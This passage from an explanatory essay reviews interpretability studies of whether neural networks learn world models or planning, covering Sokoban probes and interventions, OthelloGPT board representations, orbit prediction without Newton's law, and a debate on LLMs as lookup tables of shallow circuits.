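Sokoban is a puzzle game in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The agent can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues trained a recurrent network to play it using model-free training, meaning that the network learned from rewards and had no built-in component for predicting the results of actions. The network solved more levels when it had extra time to compute before its first move, as a planner would.

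A copy of this network has 1.29 million parameters, or about 41 million bits at 32 bits each. Even without inner walls, the 64 playable squares allow about 24 trillion arrangements of four boxes, four targets and the agent. A table with two bits for each arrangement would need about 48 trillion bits. Many of these arrangements would never occur in play, but the walls also vary, which multiplies the number of levels.

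Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes were much more accurate when given the network's activity than when given the visible board. Their predictions, drawn as arrows, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The predictions became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait for five steps.

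They then altered the plans. They built levels with a short and a long route, and changed the network's activity so that it encoded a plan to avoid the short route and start along the long one. When they made this change in the third layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8% of levels and pushed a box along it in 80.6%. Changes of similar size in directions from random probes succeeded in only 27.8% and 4.1%, respectively. The decoded plans therefore affect what the agent does.

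Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, measured how well decoding and intervention worked on much harder levels. The prediction score in the table penalizes both false alarms and misses, and a perfect score is 100.

| What the probe predicts | Prediction score | Interventions that changed the action as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in which boxes will move | 86.4 | 49.3% |
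| Direction in which the agent will move | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Which box the agent will move next | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Which target the agent will fill next | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The probe for the next box predicted slightly better than the one for the agent's direction, yet using it to intervene had almost no effect. A probe can pick up activity that accompanies a decision without causing it. Even the interventions on box directions often failed, and the agent seemed to resist pushes that would leave a box stuck. The success rate rose to 82.5% when a case counted as a success if at least one alternative direction worked without trapping the box. In most cases, once the interventions stopped, the agent formed a better plan and followed it instead.

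A failed intervention doesn't prove that the network doesn't use the information, because the researchers may have changed the wrong activity. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found a more direct way to change the plans. The network stores 96 maps of the board, called channels, and 59 of them hold planned routes. For example, high activity at a square in a "right" channel means a box there will go right. Changing the channels for the agent's movement succeeded in 53.2% of cases, while the earlier probe had reached at most 20.7%. Erasing what the 59 channels had retained from previous steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37.

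By reading the weights, they also worked out how the network forms a plan.

1. The network marks the beginnings of routes next to boxes and targets.
2. Certain weights extend each route by a square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. These weights encode how a move in each direction changes position.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along a blocked route and erases it.
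4. If two routes for the same box conflict, the one with stronger activity suppresses the other.

This resembles the layered search circuit for the grid, which marks cells outward from the goal. Multiplying the route-extending weights by 1.4 allowed the network to solve a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. The researchers found the same kinds of weights in four other separately trained networks.

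This network is the best candidate, among those described here, for using a model while it chooses a move. The model is partial, and Taufeeque and colleagues describe it as components of a transition model. The network doesn't have to store any layout, because the walls are part of its input. It needs only the rule for how moves work, which is the same at every square.

Whether the network searches is less clear. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that it doesn't generate several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value. The 2025 paper shows two routes competing and calls the network a mesa-optimizer, a learned program that itself searches. But the competing activity doesn't represent each route's length. Shorter routes usually win because they connect a box with a target sooner.

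### Othello boards and local rules

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 by 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The player then flips every trapped disc. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network, OthelloGPT, to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. Its training data did not include the board or the rules. The network has 25 million parameters, while the 64 squares allow up to about 7 × 10^29 arrangements of discs.

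*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarizes what researchers have since found inside the network. Linear probes can read the state of the board from the network's activity, and changing that activity along the probes' directions changes the moves it predicts. The network seems to work in two steps, first updating its representation of the board and then using it to find legal moves.

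Unlike the Sokoban evidence, this evidence concerns the present position, not future ones. A representation of the current board is only part of a world model, but to keep it up to date, the network must also have some way to determine which pieces each move flips.

In Othello as well, a probe can decode the board from a network that doesn't use that information to predict moves. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that even a network with one layer encodes the board in a form a linear probe can read, but only the deeper networks used this representation to predict moves. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tested seven language models and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy. They consider this much stronger evidence for a world model than earlier work. Their result shows that the finding doesn't depend on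 one type of network, but high decoding accuracy can't show that all seven use the board to choose moves.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites research from 2024 which concluded that OthelloGPT's calculations of the board correspond to a "bag of heuristics" and not to a coherent world model. The 2025 work on rule-based neurons is partly consistent with this conclusion. It describes individual neurons with decision trees, which are short series of yes-or-no questions, in this case about particular squares.

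Many local rules can still add up to an exact model. In Othello, a new disc can flip others only along the row, column and diagonals through it, and these lines share no other square. A program could therefore update the board perfectly with a small lookup table for each of the 38 lines long enough to allow a flip. Each table would list what happens for every pattern of discs on the line and every empty square where the player might move. Together the tables would have about 343,000 entries, few enough for a network of 25 million parameters to store. They would form a complete, factored model of how moves change the board.

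Whether a network has a world model therefore depends less on how many rules it uses than on whether those rules are exact and cover every case, or are shortcuts that usually work. For example, a network might assume that a disc has flipped after checking only part of its line. This shortcut could be right in most games but fail when someone sets up an unusual board.

### Accurate orbits and the wrong law of gravity

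Vafa and colleagues used a different test, which doesn't require looking inside the network. They trained a network on one task, then gave it a little data from a new task that depends on the same underlying state. If the network has learned to organize its inputs by that state, it should also use the state to generalize from the new data.

Their main example is planetary motion. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of positions, each from a different solar system. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect, with an R² (the share of variation a prediction captures) above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them.

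The network predicted forces poorly, even in our own solar system. Vafa and colleagues also trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 systems, then used a program to find the formula that best matched its answers. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One depended only on a planet's mass and ignored distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

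The orbit network is a predictor, not a policy. It has enough information to predict positions, but its failure shows that it doesn't organize this information in a way that helps with forces. The training data did little to encourage such organization, because the simulation left out the planets' pull on one another and each planet followed an ellipse. Johannes Kepler described such orbits before Newton explained them. The ellipse is a compact description of the motion, and a network can extend it to predict positions perfectly without calculating a force.

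Vafa and colleagues applied a similar test to Othello. They assigned each board a random label of 0 or 1, trained networks on a few examples, and checked whether the networks gave the same label to different move sequences that lead to the same board. A transformer that had learned to predict moves scored 0.703 out of 1, compared with 0.708 for an untrained one. It did worse than the untrained transformer at telling different boards apart, scoring 0.624 against 0.843.

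The trained networks tended to treat boards alike if they had the same legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to output the whole board, it made errors, but its incorrect boards often allowed exactly the right moves. This resembles the memory results, in which a policy needs to preserve only the distinctions that its tasks test. But two boards with the same legal moves now may have different ones later in the game, so a network that always predicted correctly would have to distinguish them. The test shows which features a network relies on most readily in a new task, but may miss other information that the network stores.

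In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure with orbits partly to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own symbol. At the start of training, the symbols for neighbouring intervals were no more alike than those for distant ones. The network had to learn their order, and a linear readout of position from its symbols reached an R² of only 0.86. Without a reliable map of space, the network could hardly calculate distances or the force that depends on them.

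Liu and colleagues instead gave their networks continuous coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. The networks now fitted ellipses to the orbits. The number of past positions they could use also affected what they learned. In Newtonian mechanics, the current and previous positions are enough to determine the next one, provided the time step is short. Networks restricted to the immediate past developed representations of force, while those with a long history continued to fit ellipses.

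The experiment shows that a design choice unrelated to size can determine whether a network learns a rule for how the world changes or a regularity in the world's history. The same changes might not fix the original network, because the new data were simpler, with one planet at a time and a sun of fixed mass.

### Language models as tables of circuits

*LLMs as Giant Lookup-Tables of Shallow Circuits*, a post from March 2026, extends the idea of many small rules to large language models. It tries to explain why the models of early 2026 seemed highly capable without showing much sign of the agent structure that Altair hoped to derive. It proposes that a language model contains an enormous number of short calculations, or circuits, and selects among them much as a program selects rows from a table. Each circuit is shallow because the network has a limited number of layers. The circuits overlap,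 so the network can hold more of them than it has neurons. The output of one circuit can also serve as the input of another.

The post's evidence is that models often seem to try one strategy after another, and less often build a new strategy from the details of a failed attempt. This impression comes from watching models work, and the post reports no measurements of their internal activity.

The author also guesses that a model with a trillion parameters holds fewer than a quadrillion circuits. Even at 16 bits per parameter, a quadrillion circuits would have only 0.016 bits each. If the number were anywhere near a quadrillion, the circuits could not be stored separately, as in a lookup table. Nearly all of them would have to be combinations of shared parts, which raises the question of what those parts represent.

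Several commenters on the post dispute that shallow circuits imply shallow behaviour. One points out that if each circuit were a single logic gate, a suitable combination could carry out any program. Another compares language models with the human brain, where crude mechanisms may produce each thought but the thoughts together achieve far more. The post concedes that long written reasoning complicates its picture, because a model that writes many intermediate steps before answering can carry out much longer calculations.

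The author replies that each word a model writes carries only about ten bits to the next step, too little for a general search. But as other commenters explain, a transformer's attention can also reach the internal activity behind earlier words. Later layers can therefore use a decision that an early layer made at a previous word, even if the model didn't write it down. The number of layers limits how far this can go, but attention can still carry much more than ten bits.

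Participants in the discussion also raised circuits for modular arithmetic, a task in which small networks learn to solve problems withheld from training. One participant recalled that such a circuit fit in a one-layer network, and saw no conflict between shallow circuits and generalization. The row-by-row rules for Othello are also shallow. To know whether a network made of such circuits uses a world model, researchers would have to find out what the circuits compute and how the network combines them.

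*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) proposes a related theory about behaviour, that a language model succeeds at a task exactly when its training data include sufficiently similar tasks. It suggests testing this with a version of chess with slightly different rules. The theory is hard to refute until someone specifies what counts as similar. For example, a new Othello game follows the same rules as the training games, even if its sequence of moves has never occurred before.

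### What varies along with size

None of these networks is large enough to store a table of its whole domain, but that doesn't mean a limit on size caused the structures inside them. Researchers chose most of the cases because they expected to find something. The Sokoban network already behaved like a planner, and researchers tested Leela on puzzles that simple rules would probably get wrong. Bush and colleagues say it remains unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

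The designs of these networks also favour certain structures. The Sokoban network applies the same small set of weights at every square, so it would be compact even without training. Sharing weights this way suits a rule that extends a route by one square anywhere on the board. The network's layers run repeatedly before each move, which gives it time to extend a route over many squares.

The training methods differ as well. Leela's network learned from the results of searches by an earlier version, and the network of Ruoss and colleagues learned from Stockfish, so both had examples of what a search would recommend. The Sokoban network learned from rewards, and OthelloGPT learned only from lists of moves. If one of these networks looks ahead and another doesn't, the training could explain the difference as easily as the number of parameters could.

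A network's design affects how well it models even a simple world. Vafa and colleagues trained several types of network to predict movements along a line with five positions. They measured how consistently each network treated the same position and how well it distinguished different ones. An LSTM, an older recurrent design, scored 0.782 and 0.921 respectively, while a transformer scored 0.483 and 0.677, even though both had learned to predict legal moves perfectly.

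Where researchers did vary size, they usually measured something other than planning. Ruoss and colleagues found that puzzle accuracy rose from 88.9% with 9 million parameters to 95.4% with 270 million, but this doesn't show whether the larger network looks further ahead. The Othello networks began to use their boards as they became deeper, but extra layers add steps of calculation as well as storage. Researchers could isolate the effect of size by training one design on the same data at many widths, with the number of layers fixed, and using interventions to see how each network makes its choices. If tight limits favour planning, the narrower networks that still perform well should rely on it more.
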